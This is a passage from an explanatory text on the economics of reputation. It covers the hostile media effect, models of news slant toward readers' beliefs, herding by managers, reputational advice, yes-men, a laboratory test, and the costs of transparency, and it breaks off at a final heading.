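Each camp thought the programmes favoured the other and guessed that the editors' personal views were opposite to its own. Vallone and colleagues found two reasons for this. First, the camps remembered the programmes differently, as their counts of favourable and unfavourable references show. Second, they disagreed about whether the content was fair, even after the researchers statistically controlled for what the students thought the programmes contained. A viewer who is sure that the truth lies mostly on one side will think that an even-handed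 account has left much of it out.

The disagreement about fairness resembles that of the residents who judged an official by their own opinion of the road. It also fits the finding that, in both camps, students who said they knew more about the conflict tended to see more bias against their side. The correlations were modest (0.31 among pro-Israeli students and 0.41 among pro-Arab students), and those who said they knew more also cared more. The models don't cover the disagreement about content, because in them everybody hears the same report.

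Lee Ross, one of the experimenters, later worked on a broader explanation that psychologists call naive realism. People tend to think they see the world as it is, so they expect anyone reasonable and well informed to agree with them. When someone disagrees, they conclude that the person is ignorant, irrational or biased. The two camps at Stanford behaved much like this. According to the Washington Post, each was certain that it was right and that the other side didn't know what it was talking about. In the town, a resident who had no doubt about the road would take any recommendation of the railway as proof of bad faith.

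Later researchers have repeatedly found the hostile media effect among people who care strongly about an issue, but it is far from universal. Before the Beirut study, Vallone and colleagues telephoned 160 registered voters just before the 1980 presidential election, and 66 percent said coverage had generally been fair. Of those who saw a bias, 89 percent thought it was against their own candidate. In several pilot studies that followed, Carter and Reagan supporters rated particular articles and showed no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of those participants felt strongly about either man, and by then the election was over.

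The Beirut study also has limits. The researchers recruited some of the students from pro-Israeli and pro-Arab associations, so those students were unusually committed. They also had no independent measure of how fair the broadcasts were. The neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli group, but Vallone and colleagues warn against concluding that this group was right, because the better-informed neutrals gave ratings about midway between those of the two partisan groups. Nobody in the experiment watched a programme that openly took one side, so although the results show that partisans can take a balanced report for a hostile one, they don't show how far a broadcaster would have to lean towards partisans before they thought it fair.

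### Two audiences with opposite suspicions

A broadcaster with viewers on both sides of an issue can't agree with all of them. Suppose the town has a northern half, whose residents are 70 percent sure of R, and a southern half, whose residents are 70 percent sure of L. If the official says R in public, northerners see a 70 percent chance that she shares their interests, and southerners see a 30 percent chance. If she says L, the figures are reversed. If she gives the two halves equal weight and cares about her reputation only on average, either answer leaves her with an average of 50 percent. She then has no reputational reason to shade her report, and even a slight concern for good policy is enough to make her honest.

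In private, she would report R to the north and L to the south. Both would trust her more if neither expected this, but once they expected it, they would learn nothing from her reports about transport or about her.

Bar-Isaac and Deb (2014), in *(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters*, find a similar contrast in a model of actions rather than advice. In the 2013 version, they give the example of a manager who answers to a finance director and a marketing director with opposite tastes. She does two projects in each period and has a natural talent for the kind that one director likes, but neither director knows which kind that is. She can also do a compromise project, which both like fairly well.

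Suppose each director values his favourite kind of project at 1, the other director's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.8. A compromise takes the manager 0.2 in effort, and a project she has no talent for takes 0.6. She values a payoff next period at 90 percent of the same payoff today. With no reputation to protect, she would do only the projects that come easily to her and earn an average of 2 per period. If both directors see both projects, she can do two compromises and earn 2.8. She keeps choosing compromises because a project that revealed her talent would please one director but lose her the other.

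If each director sees only one of the two projects, the compromise breaks down, because she can always please one director a little more without the other noticing. She ends up giving each director his favourite in the project he sees. Neither is fooled, since each knows the other project will go against him, and she earns only 1.4.

The compromise is useful to the directors because each of them values it more than half as much as what he really wants, but a compromise answer to a factual question may be useful to nobody. Suppose the official will lose her post if either half of the town thinks it less than 40 percent likely that she shares its interests. She loses the south if she says R and the north if she says L. If she says the matter needs further study, and officials of both kinds would say this equally often, both halves will still put that likelihood at 50 percent. A mixed audience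 encourages honesty when she can trade one group's approval for the other's, and vagueness when she needs both groups and can give a vague answer.

Bouvard and Levy (2020), in *Horizontal Reputation and Strategic Audience Management*, study a decision maker whose ideal reputation is in the middle because he has to influence several groups with different biases. In the equilibria they describe, he moves toward that reputation. The Beirut study suggests that he may not reach it among strong partisans, since those on both sides can see a report as hostile to them even when it seems balanced to other people.

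The balance also fails when one group has more power than the other. Another version of Maskin and Tirole's model divides voters into a majority and a minority, each of which knows what it wants, and includes officials who weigh the interests of both. If such an official cares enough about keeping her post, she sides with the majority even when she knows the policy will hurt the minority more than it helps the majority. If she cares less, she follows her judgement, and the majority votes her out if she sides with the minority.

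## Why do news outlets that want to look accurate slant toward their readers' beliefs?

The officials and mechanics in these models fear that people will doubt their motives. A newspaper may lean toward its readers' beliefs even if nobody suspects it of favouring a side. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, showed that wanting a reputation for accuracy is enough. Their working paper, which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2006, describes a news outlet with no politics and readers who want only the truth. The outlet slants its reports toward what readers already believe, because readers would take an unexpected report as a sign that the outlet is poorly informed. Earlier models had assumed that somebody wanted slanted news, whether reporters, governments or readers who enjoy having their beliefs confirmed.

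### Why an expected report makes an outlet look better

Suppose a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a nuclear reaction at around room temperature that most physicists think impossible. A reader who shares the physicists' doubts will suspect a mistake and think less of the newspaper, just as the minister would think less of an economist who predicted job losses.

Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that, for many kinds of evidence, Bayes' rule leads readers to think better of a source when its reports match what they already believe. This holds as long as a report from a good source is always stronger evidence of the truth than the same report from a poor one.

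To see how large the effect is, suppose readers think, as the minister did in the first example, that there is a 70 percent chance that a higher minimum wage won't cost jobs. An outlet reports either that jobs are safe (R) or that the rise causes losses (L). Some outlets are perfect, meaning they always know the truth and print it. The others are ordinary, and their evidence is right 80 percent of the time. Only the outlet itself knows which kind it is, and readers think the two kinds are equally common.

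In 1,000 stories like this, a perfect outlet would report R 700 times and L 300 times. An honest ordinary outlet, like the honest economist in her 1,000 consultations, would report R 620 times and L 380 times. Readers who expected every outlet to be honest would think an outlet was 53 percent likely to be perfect if it reported R and 44 percent likely if it reported L.

### How often an ordinary outlet misreports

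If readers never learn the truth, ordinary outlets can't all be honest in equilibrium. An outlet with evidence of job losses would damage its reputation by reporting them, so it would report R instead. But ordinary outlets can't always report R either, because then only perfect outlets would report L, and a single report of L would convince readers that the outlet was perfect.

The incentive to switch disappears only when both reports are equally good for the outlet's reputation. This happens when ordinary outlets report R as often as perfect ones do, 700 times in 1,000. Ordinary outlets would report R only 620 times if they were honest, so they also report it in 80 of the 380 cases where their evidence points to L, or 21 percent of them.

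In general, let θ (theta) be the readers' prior probability of R, π the probability that the outlet's evidence is right, and σ (sigma) the share of its evidence for L that the outlet reports as R. Then

σ = (2θ − 1)(1 − π) / (θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π) = (0.4 × 0.2) / (0.14 + 0.24) ≈ 0.21

The numerator is the difference between how often a perfect outlet would report R and how often an honest ordinary outlet would. The denominator is how often the ordinary outlet has evidence for L. If readers leaned neither way, the ordinary outlet would have no reason to misreport. It misreports 9 percent of its evidence for L if readers are 60 percent sure of R, and 29 percent if they are 75 percent sure. The share of outlets that are perfect doesn't appear in the formula, so even a tiny chance that an outlet is perfect gives ordinary outlets the same reason to imitate one.

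Without feedback, other outcomes are possible too. An ordinary outlet could ignore its evidence and print R at random 70 percent of the time, which would match the perfect outlet's share of R reports just as well. Gentzkow and Shapiro focus on the most informative outcome because it is the one that remains when readers have even a very small chance of learning the truth.

The outlet gains nothing by slanting its news, because readers expect the slant. Whatever it prints, they still think there is a 50 percent chance that the outlet is perfect. A single outlet that quietly became honest would lose nothing, but if readers came to expect honesty, it would be tempted to slant again.

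### What readers lose

| | Perfect outlet | Ordinary outlet if honest | Ordinary outlet in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reports that say jobs are safe | 70% | 62% | 70% |
| Correct when jobs are safe | 100% | 80% | 84% |
| Correct when the rise costs jobs | 100% | 80% | 63% |
| Correct overall, if the readers' prior is right | 100% | 80% | 78% |

Readers estimate that an ordinary outlet is right with probability π − σ(π − θ), so the slant lowers its accuracy from 80 to about 78 percent. With only their prior to go on, these readers would be right 70 percent of the time. An honest ordinary outlet would improve on that by 10 points and a slanted one improves on it by about 8, so the slant removes about a fifth of the benefit of the news.

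The loss occurs only when readers' initial belief is wrong. When the wage rise does cost jobs, the outlet reports it only 63 percent of the time. If readers were overconfident and the wage rise was as likely to cost jobs as not, the outlet would be right 74 percent of the time.

An ordinary outlet never invents job losses, so its reports of losses are as believable as before, but its reassuring reports are less believable. After reading one, a reader who knew that the outlet was ordinary would be 84 percent sure that jobs are safe, compared with 90 percent if the outlet were honest.

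### How much feedback is enough

Now suppose readers may learn the truth before they judge the outlet. A wrong report then proves the outlet is ordinary, because perfect outlets make no mistakes. A report that turns out to be correct improves the outlet's reputation, whichever side it favours. By contrast, a correct warning still made Morris's economist look biased.

Suppose an ordinary outlet shares its readers' prior and has evidence of job losses, so it thinks there is a 63 percent chance that the losses are real. Suppose also that readers expect honesty. If they are certain to learn the truth, they will put the chance that the outlet is perfect at 56 percent if its report was right and at zero if it was wrong. The outlet can then expect an average reputation of 35 percent from reporting the losses (L) and only 20 percent from reporting that there were none (R). If readers can't learn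 the truth, R gives it the better reputation, 53 percent to 44.

Suppose too that each percentage point of reputation is worth the same to the outlet. It will then be honest if readers have at least a 38 percent chance of learning the truth. An outlet with no leaning of its own would trust its evidence of losses more, so a 21 percent chance would be enough.

Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that such a threshold always exists and is below 100 percent, so an outlet may report honestly even when its readers are not certain to learn the truth. Below the threshold, the outlet slants less as feedback becomes more likely. If the outlet that shares its readers' prior expects them to learn the truth 20 percent of the time, it misreports 11 percent of its evidence for L, about half as much as without feedback, and never misreports evidence for R. The model therefore predicts little slant in weather forecasts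 or sports predictions, and much more in coverage of foreign wars or the effects of tax policy.

Slant also vanishes as the outlet's evidence becomes nearly perfect, because an outlet that is rarely wrong has few surplus reports of L to hide. Without feedback, and with readers still 70 percent sure of R, it misreports 6 percent of its evidence for L if that evidence is right 95 percent of the time, and about 1 percent if it is right 99 percent of the time. Such an outlet is also nearly certain that a false report would be exposed if anybody checked, so less feedback is needed to keep it honest. If readers have only a 5 percent chance of learning the truth, an outlet that shares their prior misreports 19 percent of its evidence for L when that evidence is right 80 percent of the time, and none when it is right 96 percent of the time.

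Short of that limit, better evidence doesn't always reduce slant. When ordinary outlets are often right, a correct report does less to convince readers that an outlet is always right, so the outlet gains less from getting the story right.

### Rivals who check the story

Feedback can come from other outlets. Gentzkow and Shapiro add rival outlets to their model, which learn the truth after the first outlet publishes its scoop and then print their own reports. The more rivals there are, the more likely a reader is to see at least one follow-up. The rivals tell the truth to protect their reputations. By the time they write, they know as much as a perfect outlet does, so they have no mistakes to hide, and a lie might be exposed.

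For the outlet with the scoop, competition only adds feedback, since readers may also learn the truth from a rival's follow-up. Suppose readers have a 5 percent chance of learning the truth by themselves. With the earlier numbers, the outlet reports honestly once readers also have a 35 percent chance of reading a rival's follow-up.

Adding outlets doesn't reduce the slant if one company owns them all and they are either all perfect or all ordinary. Perfect outlets never disagree, so if a second outlet contradicted the first, readers would know that all the company's outlets were ordinary. An ordinary company's second outlet therefore confirms the first outlet's story whether or not it is true. Gentzkow and Shapiro saw this as an argument for the American limits on media ownership that regulators were then debating. They add that common ownership may do less harm if a company's outlets can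 differ in quality.

Rivals might also want to damage the first outlet. If readers can't verify a follow-up, this gives rivals a reason to lie about a correct story. If a follow-up must contain proof and is expensive to produce, rivals won't bother to confirm a correct story but may work hard to expose a false one.

Panova (2026), in *Media market structure and confirmatory news*, finds that competition can also make honest reporting harder to sustain. In her model, two outlets report at the same time, and neither knows its own ability. Readers then choose whether to follow one outlet, both or neither next time, and each outlet wants to be followed. Suppose that able outlets are always right, the others are right 75 percent of the time, and the two kinds are equally common.

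| Readers' prior confidence in one answer | Feedback needed for honesty, one outlet | Feedback needed for honesty, two outlets |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | 45% |
| 85% | 90% | 71% |

Readers who are 80 percent sure of a belief will keep following a sole outlet even after an unexpected report that nobody can check, because the outlet is still a better guide than their own prior. The outlet can therefore be honest without losing them. If there are two outlets and they disagree, readers who can't learn the truth keep only the one that reported what they expected, so each outlet has a reason to report what readers expect. Readers who are 85 percent sure would drop a sole outlet after an unexpected report that they couldn't check, but they would keep two outlets that both printed the unexpected story, since each report supports the other. Above about 87 percent, the number of outlets makes no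 difference.

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, rival outlets always help because they report later and already know the truth. In Panova's model, rivals guess at the same time as the first outlet, so a disagreement doesn't show who was wrong. Her model is coarser in one respect, since she compares full honesty only with reports that carry no information, not with partial slant.

Many readers may never see a follow-up. Panova cites a study of Italian daily newspapers from 1992 to 2006, in which between 25 and 62 percent of a paper's readers, on average, read no other paper.

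### Stories that nobody checks unless they appear

In both models, the chance that readers learn the truth doesn't depend on what the outlet prints. But publishing a corruption story may start an inquiry that wouldn't otherwise happen. *Reputation and news suppression in the media industry* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2020) shows that in such cases, more feedback about the truth can make an outlet less forthcoming.

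Readers think a scandal is as likely as not, so the outlet has no prior belief to pander to. Suppose again that half of outlets are perfect and that an ordinary outlet's evidence is right 80 percent of the time. If publication reveals the truth half the time, an ordinary outlet with evidence of a scandal suppresses about 6 percent of its scoops. If publication always reveals the truth, it suppresses 12.5 percent. An outlet that readers already think is 80 percent likely to be perfect has more to lose and would suppress half.

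Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez use this to explain why *Newsweek* held back its reporter's story about Bill Clinton and Monica Lewinsky in January 1998. The Drudge Report, a far less influential website, published it instead. *Newsweek*'s editor, Mark Whitaker, later said that an error could have destroyed the magazine's reputation. The case fits the theory, though an editor with weak sources might hold a story simply because he thinks it may be false.

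Competition doesn't reliably prevent this slant. When two outlets receive their evidence and decide what to publish at the same time, there is an equilibrium in which both publish everything they find. But they never both do so when a leading outlet gets the story first and a smaller one may pick it up later.

### Readers on both sides

So far all readers have shared one prior. Gentzkow and Shapiro also consider two outlets and two equally large groups of readers, one leaning toward R and the other equally strongly toward L. Each reader chooses one outlet, and the outlets themselves have no leaning. Three outcomes are possible:

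- Each group reads its own outlet, and each outlet slants toward its readers.
- Everybody reads the same outlet, which is honest, while the other outlet sometimes lies and has no readers.
- Both outlets are honest, and each has equal numbers of readers from the two groups.

In the divided market, readers choose the outlet that slants their way because they think it is more accurate. When there is almost no feedback, a reader who is 70 percent sure of R expects an ordinary outlet that slants toward R to be right 78 percent of the time. She expects one that slants toward L to be right 69 percent of the time, which is less than the 70 percent she could achieve without reading anything. She objects less to a slant toward R because she thinks evidence for L, which such an outlet sometimes hides, is rare.

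An outlet with equal numbers of readers from both groups is like the official who spoke in public to a divided town. Its average reputation is the same whichever report it prints, so any chance of feedback, however small, is enough to make it report honestly.

The model doesn't predict which of the three outcomes will occur. The same readers with the same beliefs could have two honest outlets or two slanted ones, depending on how the readers happen to sort themselves. In the divided market, the outlets move further apart as their readers' beliefs become more extreme, and closer together as feedback improves. Once feedback is good enough to keep a sole outlet honest, the outlets in the divided market don't slant either.

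### Why an outlet might welcome a rule against slant

Readers would be no worse off if outlets had to report their evidence truthfully, and some would be better off. The effect on outlets is less clear, because people would pay more for honest reports but would also learn more about an outlet's quality, which is bad for an ordinary outlet.

Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that the outlet still gains if perfect outlets are rare enough, because an ordinary outlet then has almost no reputation to lose. Suppose readers think one outlet in 100 is perfect. An honest report of job losses would lower an outlet's reputation from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, and an honest report that jobs are safe would raise it to 1.1 percent.

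Without feedback, the outlet would still misreport 21 percent of its evidence for L. Readers pay before it decides what to print, so even a tiny difference in reputation determines its choice. Promising to be honest wouldn't help, because readers never see the evidence and have no reason to believe the promise. Gentzkow and colleagues note in their review that the slant depends on outlets being unable to commit to a reporting rule in advance. An outside authority would also struggle to enforce such a rule unless it could inspect the evidence.

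### Perfect outlets, knowing readers and yes-or-no reports

Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that perfect outlets always print the truth, but they also check what happens if these outlets care only about reputation, as ordinary outlets do. Honesty is still an equilibrium, because perfect outlets know what any feedback will show. There are other equilibria in which perfect outlets sometimes lie and ordinary ones copy them, but these are unstable. If perfect outlets began to report R slightly more often, readers would think better of outlets that reported R, and perfect outlets would then want to report it even more often.

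If every outlet always reports R, and readers would take a report of L as proof that an outlet was ordinary, no outlet will report L, even if it knows L is true. Gentzkow and Shapiro set this stable outcome aside as uninteresting because readers would learn nothing from the news. Their result that slant is always partial therefore depends on readers being able to count on some outlets to report an unexpected truth.

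Readers in the model also know how often ordinary outlets misreport. This limits the slant, because readers give a report of R less credit when they know that ordinary outlets print too many of them. If readers wrongly believed that every outlet reported its evidence honestly, and there were no feedback, reporting R would always be better for an ordinary outlet's reputation, so it would always report R. Readers would become more confident with every story even though they learned nothing from them.

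Actual readers probably fall between these cases. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model people who don't know how accurate their sources are and find out by comparing the reports with their own reasoning. If that reasoning is even slightly biased, people with different ideologies can come to trust very different sources and may become overconfident in their judgement. Reading sources from both sides doesn't necessarily reduce the disagreement.

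The last assumption is that outlets receive one of two signals and print one of two reports, so an outlet can slant only by printing the opposite of what the evidence shows. Real outlets more often slant by choosing which facts to report. After American troops fought a battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra in December 2003, Fox News opened its story by reporting that US forces had killed at least 54 Iraqis and captured eight while fighting off ambushes. The *New York Times* mentioned in its first sentence that Iraqis disputed the death toll, and Al Jazeera reported that the only bodies at the city's hospital were civilians'. All three accounts could be true, but they leave very different impressions.

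Gentzkow and Shapiro also study a version of their model that is closer to this situation, in which the outlet's evidence can be weak or strong but its report is still R or L. The outlet slants by requiring stronger evidence before it makes the report that readers don't expect. As before, it slants more when readers are surer of their beliefs and less when feedback is more likely.

In this version, though, the slant can help the readers it is meant to please. Suppose the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve in each state, and an outlet that reported whichever state the evidence favoured would be right 80 percent of the time. Without feedback, an ordinary outlet again reports R 70 percent of the time. Readers who are 70 percent sure of R will estimate that this outlet is right 82 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for an outlet that didn't slant. They would like it to lean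 slightly further, because weak evidence of job losses wouldn't have changed their minds if they had seen it themselves. Readers who lean equally strongly the other way would be right only 76 percent of the time relying on the same outlet.

The claim that slant harms an outlet's own readers is therefore strongest when the outlet suppresses or reverses clear evidence. Gentzkow and colleagues know of no systematic evidence on how common that is compared with selecting and summarizing facts, but they think selection and summary account for a large part of media bias. When an outlet slants by selecting and summarizing, its readers may be getting the summary they would have chosen, but the slant still misleads them more often when their prior belief is wrong. In the bell-curve example, the outlet reports job losses in only 71 percent of the cases in which they occur, compared with 80 percent without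 slant.

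## How does this differ from herding by experts who want to look competent?

An expert herds when she sets her own evidence aside and follows other experts, or the answer everyone expects, to look competent. Gentzkow and Shapiro's news outlets follow their readers' expectations for the same reason, so they are more like a fund manager who copies other fund managers than like Morris's economist, who wants to look unbiased.

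### Why a manager copies the one before her

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputation in the labour market may imitate other managers' investments and ignore their own information. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest, and the investment either succeeds or fails. An able manager has useful evidence about the outcome, while a poor manager's evidence is noise. Neither manager knows which type she is. The market judges the managers after seeing both decisions and the outcome.

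The model also assumes that able managers tend to receive the same evidence and so make the same mistakes, while poor managers' mistakes are unrelated. Agreeing with a colleague is therefore a sign of ability in itself.

Suppose that success and failure are equally likely and that half of managers are able. Able managers all receive the same evidence, which is right 80 percent of the time, and poor managers might as well toss a coin. The first manager has good evidence and invests, but the second has bad evidence. If the market expected the second manager to follow her own evidence, it would give these probabilities that she is able:

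| | She agrees with the first manager | She disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| She proves right | 65% | 53% |
| She proves wrong | 46% | 13% |

The two managers' evidence cancels out, so the second manager thinks success and failure are equally likely. Her expected reputation is 33 percent if she disagrees and 56 percent if she copies, so she copies. A mistake she shares with the first manager lowers her reputation by 4 percentage points, while the same mistake made alone lowers it by 37. Once the market expects her to copy, it learns nothing about her from her investment, and the investment's owners get no benefit from her evidence.

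Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding required able managers to make similar mistakes. In a 2000 comment, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this is true only in a special case of the model, which in this example is when the market starts out thinking success and failure equally likely. Suppose instead that everyone starts out 60 percent sure of success and that the managers' evidence is independent. After the first manager invests, the market is 74 percent sure. The second manager's bad evidence brings her estimate back to 60 percent, so she still thinks success is more likely than failure, and investing gives her a better expected reputation than refusing (48 percent against 42). If the owners gain 1 from success and lose 2 from failure, they would have refused the investment had they seen both managers' evidence.

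Here the second manager gives the answer her audience expects. The first manager influences her only by making the market more confident of success. A newspaper that prints what its readers believe has the same motive, even if it reports the story first and has nobody to copy.

People also copy one another when nobody is judging them. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) describes investors who decide in turn whether to buy, each with a private hint that is right slightly more often than not. Each investor sees what the earlier ones did but not their hints. Once buyers outnumber refusers by two, the next investor should buy whatever her own hint suggests, and so should everyone after her. If each hint is right 55 percent of the time, the group settles on the wrong decision 43 percent of the time, hardly better than the 45 percent error rate of an investor acting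 alone. These investors copy because they think the others are probably right, whereas a manager who cares about her reputation may copy an investment she expects to lose money.

### The direction of the evidence but not its strength

The managers in these examples can only invest or refuse, while an adviser can usually say how sure she is. Even so, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002), in *Professional Advice*, find that an expert who wants to look well informed can at best convey which way her evidence points, not how strongly. A well-informed adviser therefore can't stand out by making bold forecasts.

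Suppose the minister thinks job losses are as likely as not. He knows that half of economists have useful evidence, of varying strength, and the other half have only noise. An economist doesn't know which group she is in, and her evidence leaves her 70 percent sure of losses. If she reports 70 percent and the minister takes the figure at face value, he will later put the chance that she is well informed at 64 percent if jobs disappear and 17 percent if they don't. Weighted by her own 70 percent belief in losses, these average 50 percent, the same as before she reported. If she claims to be only 60 percent sure, the figures are 58 and 38 percent, and the average rises to 52.

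She gains by understating her confidence because a report works like a bet. The odds are fair for someone exactly as confident as she claims to be, and she is more confident than that. But every economist has this incentive, so the minister can't take their figures at face value. In equilibrium, he can learn only whether an economist thinks losses are more likely than not. An economist who is 51 percent sure of losses and one who is 75 percent sure give him the same warning, which leaves him 62.5 percent sure.

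If the audience's prior belief is strong enough, the expert's advice doesn't even reveal which way the evidence points. An earlier version of the paper, *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999), shows that the advice conveys no information if the audience never learns the truth. Gentzkow and Shapiro's outlets can still inform readers without such feedback, because readers can count on the perfect outlets to print what they know.

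*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) proves that full honesty is impossible in almost every model of this kind in which evidence varies continuously. In its main examples, experts lean toward the prior belief because an extreme forecast looks like the product of poor evidence. But an expert who knows her own ability may exaggerate. Able experts hold more extreme views, so if the audience expects her honest overall estimate, she can seem abler by reporting a more extreme one.

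Consulting more experts doesn't change how each one reports if their evidence is independent and none of them hears the others first. But if only the expert with the best reputation gets a reward, each may have a reason to say something different from the rest.

### Conformity without a reputation to protect

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, explains why workers agree with their supervisors even when they don't care about their reputations. Suppose a boss wants a worker to estimate job losses carefully, but can check the answer only against his own rough estimate. He can reward effort by paying more when the two estimates are close, since careful work usually brings them closer. But then the worker does best to report his best guess of the boss's estimate. If his evidence points to 50,000 job losses and he has heard that the boss expects 20,000, he will report a figure somewhere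 in between. The firm may prefer to pay him the same whatever he reports, which makes him honest but gives him no reason to work hard.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that a boss in this position should hide his opinion as long as possible, but real bosses who surround themselves with yes men usually make their opinions clear. It suggests that these bosses have bosses of their own, who would think less of a manager whose subordinates disagreed with him. That is plausible, but the post offers no data.

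Competition for promotion can also produce yes-men. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, find that employees agree too much with a supervisor when his prior opinion is strong and little information arrives later. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, media outlets slant their reports most under the same conditions.

The economist in Che and colleagues' example oversells the wage rise so that the minister won't shelve both policies. She isn't trying to improve anyone's opinion of her either. The minister already knows how able she is and what she wants, and she has no later decisions to think about. For these reasons, Che and colleagues distinguish their model from models of reputation and models of yes men.

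The remedy is also different. In that example, the minister gets 5.2 if he shelves both policies and 5.75 on average with her advice. If he let her decide, he would get 6, because she would always choose the better policy. Delegation wouldn't stop an expert from pandering to protect her reputation. Maskin and Tirole's official makes the decision herself and still chooses what voters expect.

### What happens to an adviser who proves right

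Being right helps an adviser who wants to look accurate, but it may not help one who wants to look unbiased. In the earlier examples, a correct report of job losses raised the outlet's reputation for accuracy from 50 to 56 percent but lowered the economist's reputation for being unbiased from 50 to 43 percent. Her reputation would also have risen if the minister had thought she was equally likely to be biased in either direction.

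| Who reports | What the audience judges | Whose opinion the adviser follows | Effect of proving right | Effect of feedback | Effect of extra advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris's economist | Whether she is biased | Nobody's; she avoids the suspect answer | A correct warning still damages her reputation | Limits the damage from a correct warning | Outside the model |
| Gentzkow and Shapiro's outlet | Whether its information is accurate | Its readers' | Improves its reputation | Reduces slant | Reduce slant if they check the story later |
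| Scharfstein and Stein's manager | Whether she is able | The earlier manager's | Improves her reputation, especially if she agreed | Doesn't stop her from copying | Give her somebody to copy |
| Ottaviani and Sørensen's expert | Whether she is well informed | The audience's prior belief | Improves her reputation | Makes informative advice possible | None, if their evidence is independent and none hears the others |
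| Prendergast's worker | Whether he worked hard | His boss's | Doesn't affect his pay | Would let the boss pay for accuracy | Let the boss compare answers |
| Che and colleagues' adviser | Whether her proposal beats doing nothing | Nobody's; she favours the easier proposal to sell | Comes too late to matter | None | Outside the model |

### A laboratory test with coloured balls

Researchers can seldom observe what a real expert knew when she made a forecast. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, avoided this problem by giving participants their evidence in a laboratory at Bocconi University. Each of the 94 participants played all 64 rounds in the same role, either reporter or evaluator, with randomly chosen partners.

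In each round, the reporter saw the coloured shell of a ball but not its coloured core. The ball was equally likely to come from either of two urns. In the informative urn, every shell matched its core, and in the other, the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's. The reporter told the evaluator the colour of the shell. The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter earned more when this estimate was higher, up to one euro a round. Evaluators earned more for accurate estimates.

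Blue cores were always more common, making up 60 percent of the total in some rounds and 80 percent in others. Reporters had to tell the truth about a blue shell but could call an orange shell blue. They chose their plan before seeing the shell.

When 60 percent of cores are blue, an orange shell means the core is probably orange. If the evaluator trusts the report, a reporter who sees an orange shell can expect an assessment of 44 percent for honestly reporting orange and 22 percent for falsely reporting blue. When 80 percent of cores are blue, the core is more likely to be blue even if the shell is orange. The average assessment is then 29 percent for an honest report and 38 percent for a false one.

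Experienced reporters planned to be honest 49 percent of the time when 60 percent of cores were blue, and 37 percent of the time when 80 percent were. As the theory predicts, they misreported more when the expected answer was more certain. But they misreported about half the time even when honesty would have been the better strategy with a trusting evaluator.

Some reporters may have lied because they doubted evaluators would trust them. In a separate treatment, Meloso and colleagues replaced the evaluators with computers programmed to treat every report as honest. Honesty rose to about 66 percent when 60 percent of the cores were blue and hardly changed when 80 percent were. When the computers were instead programmed to start with no firm estimate of reporters' honesty and update it from experience, reporters behaved much as they did with human evaluators.

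Reporters also differed widely, which the averages don't show. About 41 percent usually misreported in both conditions, and 30 percent were usually honest in both, even when honesty cost them money. Only 15 percent switched between honesty and lying as the theory predicts.

Evaluators rewarded reporters for being right. With 60 percent blue cores, a correct report of orange raised their average estimate of the chance that the urn was informative from 50 to 59 percent, and an incorrect one lowered it to 15 percent. But evaluators misjudged how honest reporters were. An incorrect report of blue should lower the estimate less when reporters lie more, because the report may reflect a lie and not an uninformative urn. Given how reporters actually behaved, the estimate after such a report should have been 40 percent with 60 percent blue cores, but evaluators put it at 35 percent. With 80 percent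 blue cores, it should have been 44 percent, but they put it at 30 percent. Their harshness made lying less attractive than it would have been if they had understood the reporters' behaviour.

The experiment shows that people who want to seem well informed tend to give the expected answer. It doesn't test whether they copy colleagues, because each evaluator heard only one reporter. It also doesn't test whether people give that answer to appear unbiased, because nobody had reason to suspect a reporter of favouring a colour.

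### When it helps not to watch the expert

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, shows that an audience that wants honest experts can be better off seeing only the results of their actions, not the actions themselves.

Suppose a fund manager has to choose between shares and bonds, which are equally likely to do better. An able manager always recognizes a year when shares will do better, but when bonds will do better, her evidence is a coin toss. A poor manager's evidence is always a coin toss. Half of managers are able, and no manager knows which kind she is.

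If investors see only whether the manager chose correctly, and expect her to follow her evidence, success raises their estimate of the chance that she is able to 60 percent and failure lowers it to 40 percent. She therefore follows her evidence and is right five times in eight. If investors also see what she bought, their estimate after she buys shares is 67 percent if she is right and 50 percent if she is wrong. After she buys bonds, it is 50 percent if she is right and zero if she is wrong, because an able manager would never have missed a good year for shares. Buying shares never leaves her with a worse reputation than buying bonds would, so she always buys shares. She is then right only half the time, and investors learn nothing about her ability.

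She is doing what investors think an able manager would be more likely to do. She isn't following a colleague, and she isn't following the investors' forecast, since they don't lean toward either shares or bonds.

Prat sees a possible link between his theory and a finding by Josef Lakonishok and colleagues that American pension funds performed worse than mutual funds. Pension fund managers explain their strategies to professional clients, while mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. The finding fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund also differ in other ways.

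When people can see the results of a manager's actions, it is safer to let them see the actions too, because a manager who fears a visible failure has less reason to conform. This suggests that officials should be able to keep their discussions private until people can judge the consequences. Prat notes that more than 30 countries had open-government codes, and that all of them allowed some secrecy before officials reached a decision.

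Fox and Van Weelden (2012) find in *Costly transparency* that seeing the results of an expert's decisions can hurt when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, because it encourages the expert to choose whatever is most likely to be right. For example, an inspector who is 70 percent sure that a bridge is safe should probably close it. But if her superiors judge her only by how often she is right, she has a reason to leave it open.

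An adviser can't hide her report from the person who has to act on it, but future clients could look only at how often she has been right, which could help Morris's economist. If advisers behaved as in the earlier example, a client who knew only that her last report was correct would raise his estimate of the chance that she is unbiased from 50 to 60 percent. If he also knew that the report warned of job losses, he would lower his estimate below 50 percent.

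### Telling the motives apart

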